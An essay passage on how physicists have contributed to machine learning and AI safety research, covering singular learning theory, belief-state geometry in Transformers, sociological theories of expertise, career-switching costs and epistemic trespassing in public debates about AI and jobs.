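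Watanabe showed that with *n* training examples, the free energy of a solution is approximately

*n* × loss + λ × ln *n*

and that a learner who weighs all settings by Bayes' rule will prefer the solution with the lowest total. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 2, and a more complicated one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 10. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 114 and 159, so the simple solution wins. With 10,000 examples, they are about 1,018 and 992, and the complicated one wins. The switch happens at about 7,100 examples. It resembles melting, and it could explain why a network sometimes changes its method abruptly.

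Jesse Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet work on this theory at Timaeus, a research organisation that Hoogland helped found. To use it on a real network, researchers have to estimate λ near the current parameters. They do this by randomly varying the parameters near that point and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Similarly, when a solid is heated slightly, each stiff direction takes up the same average energy, so the total energy shows how many stiff directions there are.

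Their best-known result is in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues trained a small two-layer Transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They tracked the estimated coefficient and divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off. The stages matched changes in what the model could do. It first learned which tokens often follow one another, then common longer phrases. Later it formed induction heads, parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Murfet and others had earlier found similar steps in Anthropic's toy model of superposition, where the loss fell in stages as the coefficient rose.

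The learning coefficient appeals to safety researchers as a warning signal because, unlike Nanda and colleagues' measurements of grokking, it does not require them to know what they are looking for. A jump in the coefficient could indicate that something in the network had reorganised, but researchers would still need other methods to find out what.

However, the theory does not exactly match how developers train networks. Watanabe's learner considers every possible setting, while training moves a single network step by step and can get stuck. The formula also holds only for large numbers of examples, and estimates of the coefficient depend on how researchers set up the random movement. The signal may also be too weak in practice, because a dangerous new habit might change very little in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and its effect on the coefficient could be hidden by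 many harmless changes.

### Beliefs inside a Transformer

James Crutchfield and other physicists developed computational mechanics from the 1980s onwards to study processes that look partly random. They ask what an observer has to remember about a process's past to predict its future as well as possible. Paul Riechers, a physicist, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, founded Simplex to apply the theory to neural networks.

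Suppose a machine repeats a cycle of three steps: print 0, print 1, then print 0 or 1 at random. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment gives each step a one-third chance of being next. If the machine prints 0, that 0 came from either the first step or the random one, and the first step is twice as likely to have produced it. The observer now gives "print 1" a 2/3 chance of being next and "print 0" a 1/3 chance.

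| Seen so far | "Print 0" is next | "Print 1" is next | "Random" is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In the last two rows, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a model that predicted only the next digit could treat the two cases as the same. But the observer's beliefs differ, and so do the predictions for the digit after that. According to the theory, a good predictor has to keep the cases separate.

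In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained a small Transformer on the output of a process with three hidden states. The Transformer saw only the tokens, never the states. An observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For this process, the observer never becomes certain, and the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. With a linear probe, the researchers found the predicted fractal in the Transformer's activations, and the pattern grew sharper during training.

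This is a better prediction than most in the study of neural networks, because the theory specified a detailed and unusual shape before anyone looked for it. No such theory predicted the maps of cities that Gurnee and Tegmark found. But the researchers who tested this prediction fitted their probe to beliefs they had already calculated, so, like other probes, it cannot show that the network uses the pattern.

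As with Anthropic's toy model, the main objection is that the researchers knew the hidden structure in advance, which nobody does for a language model. The hidden process behind human writing would also have a huge number of states, since 20 independent yes-or-no facts about a text already give about a million combinations. An activation of a few thousand numbers is far too small to give each combination its own direction. A language model would have to compress its beliefs, for example by storing a separate belief for each fact, and researchers would need to predict the compressed form before they could test for it.

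### What physicists could add

In July 2025, Apart Research, which runs weekend research contests, held the AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge with Timaeus and PIBBSS, offering $2,000 in prizes. Hoogland and Riechers spoke, and Eric Michaud was a mentor. The organisers thought AI safety, and interpretability in particular, had many experiments but too little theory to explain them. They hoped physicists would supply that theory, because physicists are used to moving between theory, experiment and simulation and to deciding which details to ignore. One of the five problem areas was finding quantitative limits on how an AI system can behave, which is similar to the Los Alamos calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

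The organisers also warned participants that words such as "universality" might not mean the same thing in AI, and that they should not treat an analogy as a law. Henighan and colleagues' "nearly universal" exponents show why the warning was needed. The organisers expected most projects to make only small advances. They told participants to start from a safety problem and then look for a method, which guards against physicists choosing problems because their tools fit.

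Steven Byrnes has moved away from physics. He studies how the brain's built-in drives lead people to care about one another, because designers of a future brain-like AI might need to give it similar motives. His arguments are mostly verbal, with few power laws, phase diagrams or exact solutions. They are harder to test than predictions about existing networks, since nobody has built the kind of AI he has in mind. But he asks what motives a powerful system would have, a question that researchers cannot yet answer by measuring a network's learning coefficient or mapping its beliefs.

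## How a physicist becomes a contributing expert in machine learning

A weekend contest can show physicists what AI safety researchers work on, but it cannot make them part of the field. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have spent years studying the difference between knowing about a science and being able to do it. In the mid-1990s Collins began long fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and by the end of the decade he was discussing technical physics with them, although he was not a physicist.

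### Reading, talking and doing

Collins and Evans distinguish five levels of knowledge of a subject, and *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* outlines their scheme on one page. The last column adds examples from machine learning.

| Level | What the person has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | A fact that does not help anyone do anything | Knows that language models predict the next token |
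| Popular understanding | A grasp of what settled findings mean | Can explain why larger models have a lower loss |
| Primary source knowledge | Knowledge from reading the field's own papers | Can quote the scaling exponents from 2020 |
| Interactional expertise | Fluency in the field's language, without the ability to do its work | Knows which of those exponents researchers no longer trust, and why |
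| Contributory expertise | The ability to do the field's work and add to it | Can design and run the experiments that give a better exponent |

A single fact that fits on a beer mat, such as how a bishop moves, is not enough to teach someone to play chess.

Newcomers are most likely to underestimate the gap between reading papers and speaking the field's language. For instance, the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 contained a bug, so a newcomer who took it from the paper would have got the wrong ratio of training text to model parameters. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015) explain in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* that fluent speakers can tell which papers matter and which are out of date, while people who have only read the literature are much more likely to misjudge this.

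Insiders also judge results by who produced them. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) lists criteria that gravitational-wave physicists applied to their colleagues, including honesty in earlier joint work, past failures, the size of the university and even nationality. Some of these are plainly prejudices, but others are informative, and a newcomer would not know them even after reading every paper.

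Collins could argue at the level of an insider without being able to do the work. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Collins and Evans (2015) reproduce part of it in *Expertise Revisited I*. LIGO's physicists had tested a 40-metre prototype detector and wanted to build 4-kilometre ones. Collins, who took his case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, said that they did not yet understand the noise in such detectors well enough to spend $100 million on them.

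Barish replied that the prototype could already detect a movement of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, which was all that LIGO needed. A gravitational wave stretches every length by the same fraction. A movement of 10⁻¹⁹ metres is a fraction of 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ over the prototype's 40 metres and 2.5 × 10⁻²³ over LIGO's 4,000 metres. LIGO would therefore be a hundred times more sensitive with the same control of noise. Collins anticipated the argument and supplied the two lengths himself.

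Collins and Evans concluded that a person can understand a practice by talking with the people who do it, without taking part. The boldest form of their hypothesis is that such a person could become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They did not really believe this in 2007, when they began testing how well blind people could pass as sighted in conversation, and they were surprised to find no point at which the hypothesis failed. They admit that it is hard to test, because researchers must show that the person learned only from talk and had every chance to learn. They also suspect that fluency fades without regular contact with practitioners.

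### Whether immersion is necessary

Most of what practitioners know is *tacit*, meaning they use it without stating it. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte follow Collins in dividing tacit knowledge into three types. *Relational* knowledge is something people could write down but have not. For instance, Porian and colleagues eventually wrote down that a long warm-up wastes the training of small models. *Somatic* knowledge is a trained skill, such as a theorist's fluency at the blackboard or, probably, an engineer's ability to see from a loss curve that a run has gone wrong. *Collective* knowledge belongs to a group and includes its sense of which questions are worth asking and what counts as an answer.

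In 2014 Goddiksen criticised this scheme for leaving contributory expertise vague. It is unclear, for example, whether a sociologist who has spent years among physicists becomes a contributory expert by making a remark over coffee that solves a problem. A chemist or a master's student can be useful in a physics laboratory without being able to do a researcher's job. Goddiksen suggested drawing the line either by whether a person's work helps the field to progress or by whether it would earn co-authorship of a scientific paper. He also doubted that immersion was necessary. Students learn much of a field's language from teaching assistants and exercises, and he saw no reason in principle why they could not learn the basics from papers alone.

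Reyes-Galindo and Duarte rejected the test of progress, because scientists on opposite sides of a controversy often think their rivals are experts who are harming the field. They liked the test of authorship. Duarte had found that in the study of ancient climates, technicians who wash cores of sediment and prepare samples do not become authors, while people who help interpret the data do. On immersion, they conceded that a determined student could, in theory, pick up relational and somatic knowledge without an expert's help, but they argued that collective knowledge comes only from living in the group. They pointed out that technically skilled outsiders who try to contribute without joining a community often get a reputation as cranks, particularly in physics. Collins has claimed that he could identify a relevant problem in gravitational-wave physics better than a graduate student new to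 the field, though perhaps not a relevant solution.

This reply is partly true by definition. If "interactional expertise" includes immersion, nobody can have it without immersion, however well they understand the subject. The claim that matters to a physicist is that people who only read will choose worse problems and trust the wrong results. Much of the evidence for this claim comes from physics and climate science, where outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiments.

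In machine learning, by contrast, anyone with a modest computer can train a small network and correct some of their own mistakes by seeing where it fails. Outsiders can sometimes check even expensive work, as Epoch AI did when it found the bug in DeepMind's formula. But Epoch's researchers already spoke the field's language, and an insider had to confirm the cause. A few companies also hold the knowledge of how to train the largest models, and they publish little about it. A physicist could probably learn to study small networks with little help, but would have to join one of these companies to learn how to train a frontier model.

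### How physicists managed LIGO

Gary Sanders became LIGO's project manager without having done research on gravitational waves. He had a doctorate in high-energy physics from MIT and had worked at several particle physics laboratories, including Los Alamos, according to Caltech Archives' *Gary H. Sanders Oral History Interview*. He later managed the construction project for the Thirty Meter Telescope, also outside his field. Barish told CERN Courier that LIGO had plenty of people who understood physics and interferometers, but that people who could develop the new technologies were harder to find and the project also needed stronger engineering and management.

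Such a manager has to make technical decisions that the researchers will respect. In *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, Collins and Sanders (2007) drew on interviews with two directors of large projects and concluded that the directors relied on interactional expertise and *referred expertise*, which is expertise from one field applied indirectly in another. For example, someone who has run particle physics experiments knows how experiments go wrong, even with unfamiliar apparatus.

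In 2016 Collins and colleagues divided this idea in two. *Referred discrimination* is skill in judging scientists. An experienced manager knows that champions of a method will insist that it is simple and ready to use and that the alternatives are hopeless, and knows when to discount their claims. This skill works in a new field without much knowledge of its content. *Technical referred expertise* is the transfer of a method or piece of knowledge, and it works only if the newcomer first gains interactional expertise in the new field. Otherwise the newcomer supplies what Collins and colleagues call a deliverable, such as the solution to a set of equations, and the field's experts have to work out what to do with it.

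The physicists' mistakes in machine learning partly fit this account. Henighan and colleagues, for example, applied the physicist's idea of universal exponents to AI before anyone had checked that it held there. But they were already working alongside engineers in an AI laboratory. Omitting the embedding table is harder to blame on newcomers, because other teams did the same. Interactional expertise protects people only from errors that their colleagues know about.

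The line between being able to discuss a science and being able to contribute to it is also unclear. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that peer reviewers and committee members rely mainly on interactional expertise and yet clearly contribute to a science. They call this kind of difficulty philosophically irritating but harmless. It matters more when deciding whether a physicist who mainly directs other people's research on neural networks is a contributing expert.

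### Routes and times

80,000 Hours, a non-profit organisation that gives career advice, reports that a few outstanding people with other quantitative backgrounds have made the switch to AI safety within a year. The same guide, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, warns that other people may need several years to build up their skills. It gives these times for some of the steps:

| Step | Time |
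|---|---|
| Reproducing a typical machine learning paper | A few hundred hours |
| A residency at OpenAI | 6 months |
| Work as a research assistant, to qualify for a doctorate | 1 to 2 years |
| A doctorate | 4 to 6 years |

DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical paper in 300 hours. That is about eight weeks of full-time work, or seven months of ten-hour weeks alongside another job. A hiring manager at Anthropic gave a similar test, which was to add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, within a few weeks. A physicist who already programs well could therefore be ready for a job interview within a year. But these tests are for people who carry out research, and the guide says the vast majority of those who lead it have doctorates.

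Physicists already know the mathematics, mainly calculus, linear algebra and statistics. However, 80,000 Hours considers mathematics much less important than programming and practical experience of training networks, at least for experimental work. Theoretical research needs more mathematics but offers fewer jobs. A physics doctorate also gives practice in setting one's own research agenda, which 80,000 Hours regards as probably the main benefit of a doctorate. Physicists still have to learn the standard software, such as PyTorch, the engineering habits that keep large programs working, and what safety researchers are worried about.

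Parts of the guide describe hiring around 2023, before AI wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged. Programming tests may now be less useful to employers than they were then. If so, the judgement that Collins and Evans say comes from immersion probably matters more, because an AI system can write the code for an experiment whether or not the experiment is worth running.

Training programmes try to provide immersion quickly. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) gives trainees mentors who mostly do experimental research. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches the engineering through a fixed curriculum. 80,000 Hours suspects that this curriculum is very hard to follow without a mentor, and reports that many people who try to learn the subject alone find it tough. This is practical support for Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, though people studying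 alone may also give up for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge.

Kaplan took a different route, through collaboration. He was already a physics professor when he began working with researchers at OpenAI who trained networks every day. He helped write their 2018 paper on batch size, and the scaling laws paper followed in 2020. He could contribute this quickly because his colleagues supplied the code, the data and the knowledge of what had been tried. Collins, who did not intend to do physics himself, needed several years among physicists just to become fluent in their field, which suggests that a newcomer without colleagues like Kaplan's would take longer than he did.

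### What changing fields costs

Stories about outsiders usually concern the ones who succeeded, such as the physicists who helped found molecular biology, but a fair test has to count everyone who switched. In 2025 Hill and colleagues published a large study of this kind in *Nature*, on what they call the pivot penalty. They found that researchers who moved from one research community to another had less success in publishing and their work had less impact on later research. The results supported the explanation that these researchers leave behind their expertise, reputation and professional contacts.

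In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied whether people at the start of a career, who have less to leave behind, escape the penalty. They analysed 171,347 doctoral applications to one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the doctorate. They measured the distance between two subjects on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing the words in about ten million abstracts. The average switch was 0.305. Physics to astronomy was 0.32, and physics to machine learning is probably further.

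The university admitted 15.0 per cent of applicants. After allowing for grades, test scores, previous university, research experience and other differences, the average switcher's chance of admission was 0.80 percentage points lower, about the effect of a 0.06 drop in undergraduate grades on a four-point scale. Switchers who enrolled also took longer to finish, and at any given time their graduation rate was 10.7 per cent lower than other students'. If 20 of every 100 remaining students graduated in a given year, about 18 of every 100 comparable switchers would. For a switch of distance 0.64, such as from psychology to neuroscience, the same model gives a rate about 21 per cent lower.

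Xiang and colleagues found no reliable sign that switchers were more likely to do outstanding work, an advantage that might have justified the penalties. Switchers published about as many papers as other students and received about as many citations, and they were no more likely to reach the top fifth of their year group on either measure. They showed a hint of an advantage in the number of papers under one of the three ways of measuring a switch, but not under the other two.

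These results come from a single university, and Xiang and colleagues do not claim that switching itself delays graduation, since a restless student might both switch subjects and leave early. They matched students to publications by name and counted the 28.4 per cent of enrolled students they could not match as having published nothing. Some of these students must have published under another form of their name, which would make any difference between the groups harder to see.

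Reaching the top fifth of a year group is also a much smaller achievement than Kaplan's or Hopfield's. A sample of a few thousand doctoral students is too small to show whether switchers are unusually common among the one in ten thousand researchers whose work changes a field. It does show that a typical switcher should not expect an advantage from being an outsider, and the success of a few famous converts does not contradict this.

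The timing of a switch may also matter. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive tenth of scientists changed topic less often than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more often after that. One explanation is that young scientists often change topic because the old one was going badly, while established scientists can take the risk. Kaplan and Tegmark both switched late, with secure university posts, and so could have returned to physics if AI had not worked out. This pattern does not contradict the pivot penalty, since most changes of topic are much smaller than a move to a new research community, and the most productive scientists may be able to do more things.

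A recommendation from a researcher in the new field appeared to remove about three-quarters of applicants' disadvantage in admissions. The effect was statistically significant by two of the three measures of distance, but not by the main one. Xiang and colleagues suggest that such a letter reassures the committee that the applicant knows the field and is serious about it. Kaplan's collaborators at OpenAI may have done something similar for him.

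### Five careers

Degrees are a poor way to decide who has become an expert. After the Chernobyl accident, scientists advising on contaminated pastures in north-west England focused on radioactive isotopes, soils and plants, and overlooked what the local farmers knew about managing sheep. Collins and colleagues describe the farmers as having relevant expertise but no certificates. Collins and Evans regard experience as the best criterion, though it does not guarantee competence.

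Outsiders can look for evidence of a person's experience in machine learning. A contributing expert should be able to run experiments without help and should have results that have passed peer review or, better, been replicated by others. Other researchers in the field should use the person's methods and have accepted some of the person's corrections to their work. No single test is enough, because a popular method can be wrong and peer reviewers sometimes miss errors.

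Kaplan does best on the last of these tests. OpenAI used his fits to help design GPT-3, and dozens of later papers have produced their own scaling laws. Others found that his advice on model size was wrong, but Porian and colleagues ran hundreds of experiments to find out why. This is also a sign that he belongs to the field, since researchers don't go to such trouble over work they don't take seriously. It is unclear how much of the experimental work he did himself. But the test of working unaided suits this field badly, because ten people wrote the 2020 paper and few of them could have done it alone. By Collins and Evans's definition, he is a contributory expert.

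Amodei, like Sanders, is a physicist who manages other people's science. Sanders had never done research on gravitational waves, but Amodei was the first author of Deep Speech 2 in 2016 and guided the scaling work four years later, so he was a contributory expert before he became a chief executive. It is harder to say whether he still is one. His recent public work consists mostly of essays, interviews and forecasts, and running a company leaves little time for experiments. He talks every day with people who train models, so he should still be fluent in the field and can probably judge which of his researchers to believe. That is enough to direct a laboratory, but it does not show that he could still find the mistake in a failed training run.

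Whether Tegmark is a contributing expert depends on what counts as doing the work. His name is on papers about addition, maps and truth in language models, but his students and collaborators are usually listed first, and he only advised on the test of sparse autoencoders. If the standard is authorship, as in Duarte's study of climate science, choosing the question and interpreting the result count as contributions, and he qualifies easily. Several of the papers have only two authors, so his share is unlikely to have been small. If the standard is being able to train and probe a network by himself, the papers don't show whether he meets it. He may fall on the border that Collins and colleagues left unsettled.

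His former student Ziming Liu is a clearer case. Liu worked on the theory of grokking, on the Clock and the Pizza, and on KANs, which scientists and engineers have since adapted for many purposes. He was first author of the paper that introduced KANs, and he explains the code to its users himself. Insiders accepted his corrections only in part, and later researchers argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method. He also accepted correction himself, and the 2025 version of the KAN paper makes much weaker claims about language models than the first. Liu learned machine learning while he was still a student in a physics department, so he did not really convert.

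Kantamneni ran his test of sparse autoencoders in a training programme for safety researchers. His findings cast doubt on a result from an Anthropic team, and by July 2026 he was publishing from Anthropic, which is strong evidence that insiders take his work seriously. But he came from computer science and had already worked with Tegmark, so his success doesn't show much about how fast a programme can retrain a physicist. Measuring that would require following every physicist a programme admitted, including those who went back to physics.

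## Whether a retrained physicist is still trespassing

Kaplan, Amodei and Tegmark know how to study neural networks, but people also ask them about jobs, human extinction and what the law should be. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls experts who give confident opinions on subjects outside their competence *epistemic trespassers*. His main example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud.

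### Evidence and skill

For Ballantyne, a field is a set of questions, and the set may be very small. Someone is an expert in a field at a particular time if they have enough evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Degrees and titles do not count. Ballantyne considers Newton an expert on the physics of his day even though many of Newton's views were mistaken, so Kaplan's bad advice about model size does not prove that he was trespassing in 2020.

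An expert from another field can lack the evidence, the skill to judge it, or both. A physicist who comments on employment may be good at statistics but not know the labour market studies, or she may have the figures without knowing how to read them. For example, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2 per cent in September 2025 to 6.4 per cent the following March. A labour economist would first ask whether the figures are seasonally adjusted, since many young people start looking for work in the summer.

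Ballantyne is most concerned with *hybridized questions*, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for instance, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. He thinks such questions are common and that researchers who answer them often trespass without noticing.

Anyone who notices that they are trespassing has a reason to be less confident, even if they have learned nothing new about the answer. Ballantyne contrasts this with a mechanic who has a reliable five-minute test for an engine fault, and so can safely skip one that takes hours. A trespasser can't reason like the mechanic, because she knows that her own field's methods are not enough for the question.

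Ballantyne recommends one of two responses. The trespasser can gain the missing expertise, as the philosopher Al Mele did when he learned enough science to judge scientists' claim to have shown that free will is an illusion. Otherwise, she can stop giving confident answers to the hybridized question and either keep to narrower questions within her field or say what would follow if another field established some fact. Ballantyne objects only to confident opinions. He thinks people may investigate questions beyond their competence, so a physicist who begins experimenting on neural networks has done nothing wrong.

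### Three defences

A trespasser might reply that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, a defence Ballantyne accepts for astrology. Someone who believes that AI is unlike any earlier technology might say the same about labour economics, but he would need to know a good deal of labour economics to be sure that it was irrelevant.

A trespasser might also claim that evidence from her own field settles the question. Ballantyne asks why others would then still be arguing about it. The trespasser might have an answer if she had just discovered the evidence, but on most disputed questions nobody has evidence that strong.

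He expects the most common defence to be that the trespasser's skills transfer. To test this, he turns to an experiment from 1908, which other researchers repeated in 1941 with schoolboys in Cincinnati. The boys fired an air gun at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target was not where it seemed to be. Only one of two groups heard an explanation of this effect before shooting. When the researchers changed the depth of the target, the boys who knew the principle needed fewer shots to hit it.

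Water makes things look roughly a quarter shallower than they are, and more at a low angle. A target 12 centimetres down seems about 3 centimetres too high, and one 4 centimetres down seems about 1 centimetre too high. A boy who has only learned to aim 3 centimetres low will miss the shallower target, but one who knows the principle can work out the new correction.

This is only limited encouragement for physicists, because the two tasks were very similar. Psychologists call transfer between similar tasks *near* transfer, and many doubt that *far* transfer, between quite different tasks, happens often. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling corn in the street failed at similar sums on paper. People can also apply a skill where it does not belong. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters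 gave a number.

Ballantyne allows that expertise is more likely to transfer when the expert knows that the two fields share the same deep structure. Hopfield had good reason to believe this about magnets and his network, because the same mathematics describes both. Henighan and colleagues had no comparable reason to call their scaling exponents "nearly universal", so that claim was partly a guess. *Is AI Physical?*, a post that favours using physics to study AI, warns that theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity and to see everything as a Gaussian, or bell curve.

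Even an expert whose skills transfer perfectly still lacks evidence about the new subject. A physicist who is good at fitting curves may not know how small models behave when their learning rate is badly tuned, or how firms have used earlier technologies. She has to learn the evidence for each subject separately. Since Ballantyne treats fields as sets of questions, a physicist who moves into AI stops trespassing one question at a time. A new job title or a second doctorate does not make her an expert on all of AI.

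*On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* argues that Ballantyne makes transfer look too hard because he relies on decades-old psychology experiments and defines a track record too narrowly. Ballantyne says we should not believe a classical pianist who claims to play jazz until we hear her play. The post argues that a record of picking up new styles by ear would also be evidence. Adam Jermyn's varied work before AI is a record of that kind. The post also argues that someone who is good at statistics can look up the necessary background quickly. Looking up background works less well in machine learning, as the bug in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows.

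### Six questions about AI

The table applies Ballantyne's standard to six questions people ask physicists in AI. "Insiders" are people who have, or could reasonably claim, enough evidence and skill to answer.

| Question | Fields needed | Physicists who are insiders | Lifelong machine learning researchers who are insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does loss scale? | Experiments on training; statistics | Those who have worked on such experiments, such as Kaplan and Henighan | Those who have worked on such experiments |
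| What does a network compute? | Interpretability; sometimes neuroscience | Those who test networks by intervention, such as Tegmark and his students | Those who study the inside of networks |
| When will AI research be automated? | Machine learning engineering; testing of AI systems; economics of research; forecasting | On the engineering only | On the engineering only |
| What will happen to jobs? | Labour economics; knowledge of how firms adopt technology; machine learning | On what AI can do | On what AI can do |
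| How likely is a catastrophe? | Machine learning; computer security; biology; politics; risk analysis | On parts of the question | On parts of the question |
| What should governments regulate? | Law; economics; public administration; machine learning | On how AI systems behave | On how AI systems behave |

The last two columns are almost the same. A retrained physicist who has done the experiments has much the same expertise as a computer scientist who has done them, and the experiments don't make either an expert on jobs or law. A lifelong researcher who has never trained a large model is also an outsider on how loss scales. Expertise can also lapse, because Ballantyne ties it to a particular time. For example, someone who stopped following the subject in 2021 would still recommend the wrong model size.

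Gurnee and colleagues came close to following Ballantyne's advice in 2026, when they compared part of a language model with a theory of consciousness. They were experts in what the network computes, but they left open whether it has experiences, a question that answering also requires neuroscience and philosophy.

Laboratory staff see results on automating AI research that outsiders cannot check, though they have gaps in their evidence too. They may know how much of their own code AI writes, but they also need to know how much the extra code speeds up discovery, which is partly an economic question.

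### The quarrel over jobs

The clearest charge of trespassing came from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who formerly led AI research at Meta. Amodei has said that AI could eliminate nearly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In April 2026 LeCun replied that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labour market", according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). He told people to listen to economists who had spent their careers on the subject.

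LeCun's complaint was not about physicists, since he also told people to ignore OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the computer scientists Bengio and Hinton, and himself. In another post, he wrote that Hinton understood the subject even less than Amodei.

About two weeks after the April remarks, LeCun gave a confident answer in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He said there was "nothing qualitatively different between the previous technological revolutions and this one", and that everyone would become a boss who manages AI agents. Angelo reports that he also advised high school students to go to college despite the warnings. LeCun may have been passing on what economists had told him, and Ballantyne accepts that people can responsibly rely on expert testimony. But LeCun gave the view as his own, so he was trespassing too by the standard he had set for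 Amodei.

Economists cannot settle the dispute alone either, because it depends on what AI can do, which is a question about machine learning. LeCun calls AI "just another set of tools", while Amodei calls it a "general labour substitute for humans". If Amodei is right, the history of earlier tools is a weaker guide, because displaced workers could not easily move to tasks that machines cannot do.

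Extra expertise in one field adds little to a forecast that depends on several, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. A forecast about jobs might require four correct judgements: what AI will be able to do, what it will cost, how fast firms will adopt it and how employers will change their hiring. Suppose an AI researcher has a 90 per cent chance of being right on the first and 60 per cent on each of the others. If the judgements are independent, the researcher will get all four right 19 per cent of the time. Raising the first figure to 99 per cent increases this only to 21 per cent, while a team with 90 per cent on all four would be right 66 per cent of the time. In such a case, the researcher would do much better to find an economist than to learn more about AI.

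### Catastrophe and regulation

The physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air needed little besides nuclear physics and the theory of radiation, which was their own field. Tegmark's "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of superintelligence, depends partly on how companies behave, how secure their computers are and what governments do, and nobody has all the expertise needed to estimate it.

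*Why the Swedes are losing the AI debate* (Olsson, 2023) presents the quarrel over Tegmark's proposed six-month pause in AI development as "clashing AI speculations" between physicists and engineers. The letter calling for the pause had over 33,000 signatures. That division doesn't fit the people involved very well. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both computer scientists, worked with Tegmark on the 2024 proposal for AI systems with guaranteed safety. Some lifelong computer scientists share the physicists' worry about catastrophe, and they also lack much of the evidence.

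*No Trespassing!*, a philosophy paper on how laypeople choose between experts, argues that someone who can assess claims about how viruses evolve will usually lack the competence to judge whether lockdowns do more good than harm. The same applies to AI regulation. An interpretability researcher can say how often a test misses a dangerous ability, but she is no better placed than other people to decide how much economic growth to give up for a safer test. She can make a conditional claim, such as that a law requiring the test would miss one dangerous model in ten. Amodei has written essays on policy and Tegmark has campaigned for the pause. Both may speak as citizens, but their expertise supports only some of the steps in their arguments.

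### Authority and overlap

DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that a good account must explain why trespassing is wrong even when trespassers do not admit to it. Ballantyne's argument mainly concerns people who realise what they are doing. DiPaolo thinks trespassing is wrong because trespassers abuse their authority as experts and neglect the vulnerability of novices, who are in a poor position to check them.

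On this view, the audience matters. Economists can correct Amodei if he guesses at future unemployment over dinner with them, but if he does so in a newspaper, many readers will believe him because he runs an AI company. Olsson introduces Tegmark as a physicist, a machine learning researcher and an MIT professor. Tegmark's experience in machine learning is relevant to some of his warnings, but the other titles mostly add prestige. DiPaolo's account explains why a famous person's careless forecast does more harm than a student's, but Ballantyne's test is more useful to forecasters who want to know how far to trust their own conclusions.

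Disclaiming expertise may help. *Artificial intelligence, extrapolation, and physical constraints* (2024), a post on a physics blog, begins by mocking the "arrogant physicist" who lectures other fields, says that its author is not an expert on AI, and invites readers to dismiss what follows. The stakes are higher in court, and *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses still trespass if they merely add that they are not speaking as experts. LeCun's case suggests that a disclaimer may also fail to restrain the speaker, since he made one in April and still gave his views in May.

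Other philosophers object that Ballantyne treats fields as more separate than they are. Competence comes in degrees, and many fields overlap, so training in one often gives a person some authority in a neighbouring one. Physics shares almost nothing with labour law, but statistical physics shares much of its mathematics with the theory of neural networks, so a physicist who finds an error in a derivation there is entitled to point it out.

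This objection is right about finding errors, which often takes less expertise than finding the answer. Besiroglu and colleagues did not need DeepMind's private data to see that its exponent was implausibly precise. But the disagreement is partly about words. Ballantyne allows trespassers a "right of way", or *easement*, if they work with experts from the other field, and Kaplan had one through his colleagues at OpenAI. The critics would say that he was not trespassing at all, but they and Ballantyne would both let him publish. They differ over a physicist working alone. Ballantyne would ask her to justify her confidence, while the critics would be readier to welcome her. The critics' attitude seems better if she writes about neural networks, and Ballantyne's if she writes about employment.

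Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, take a position between the two. They think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they also need to know whom to defer to and when to be cautious in disagreeing, which people mostly learn from long experience in a field. Collins and Evans make a similar point about immersion.

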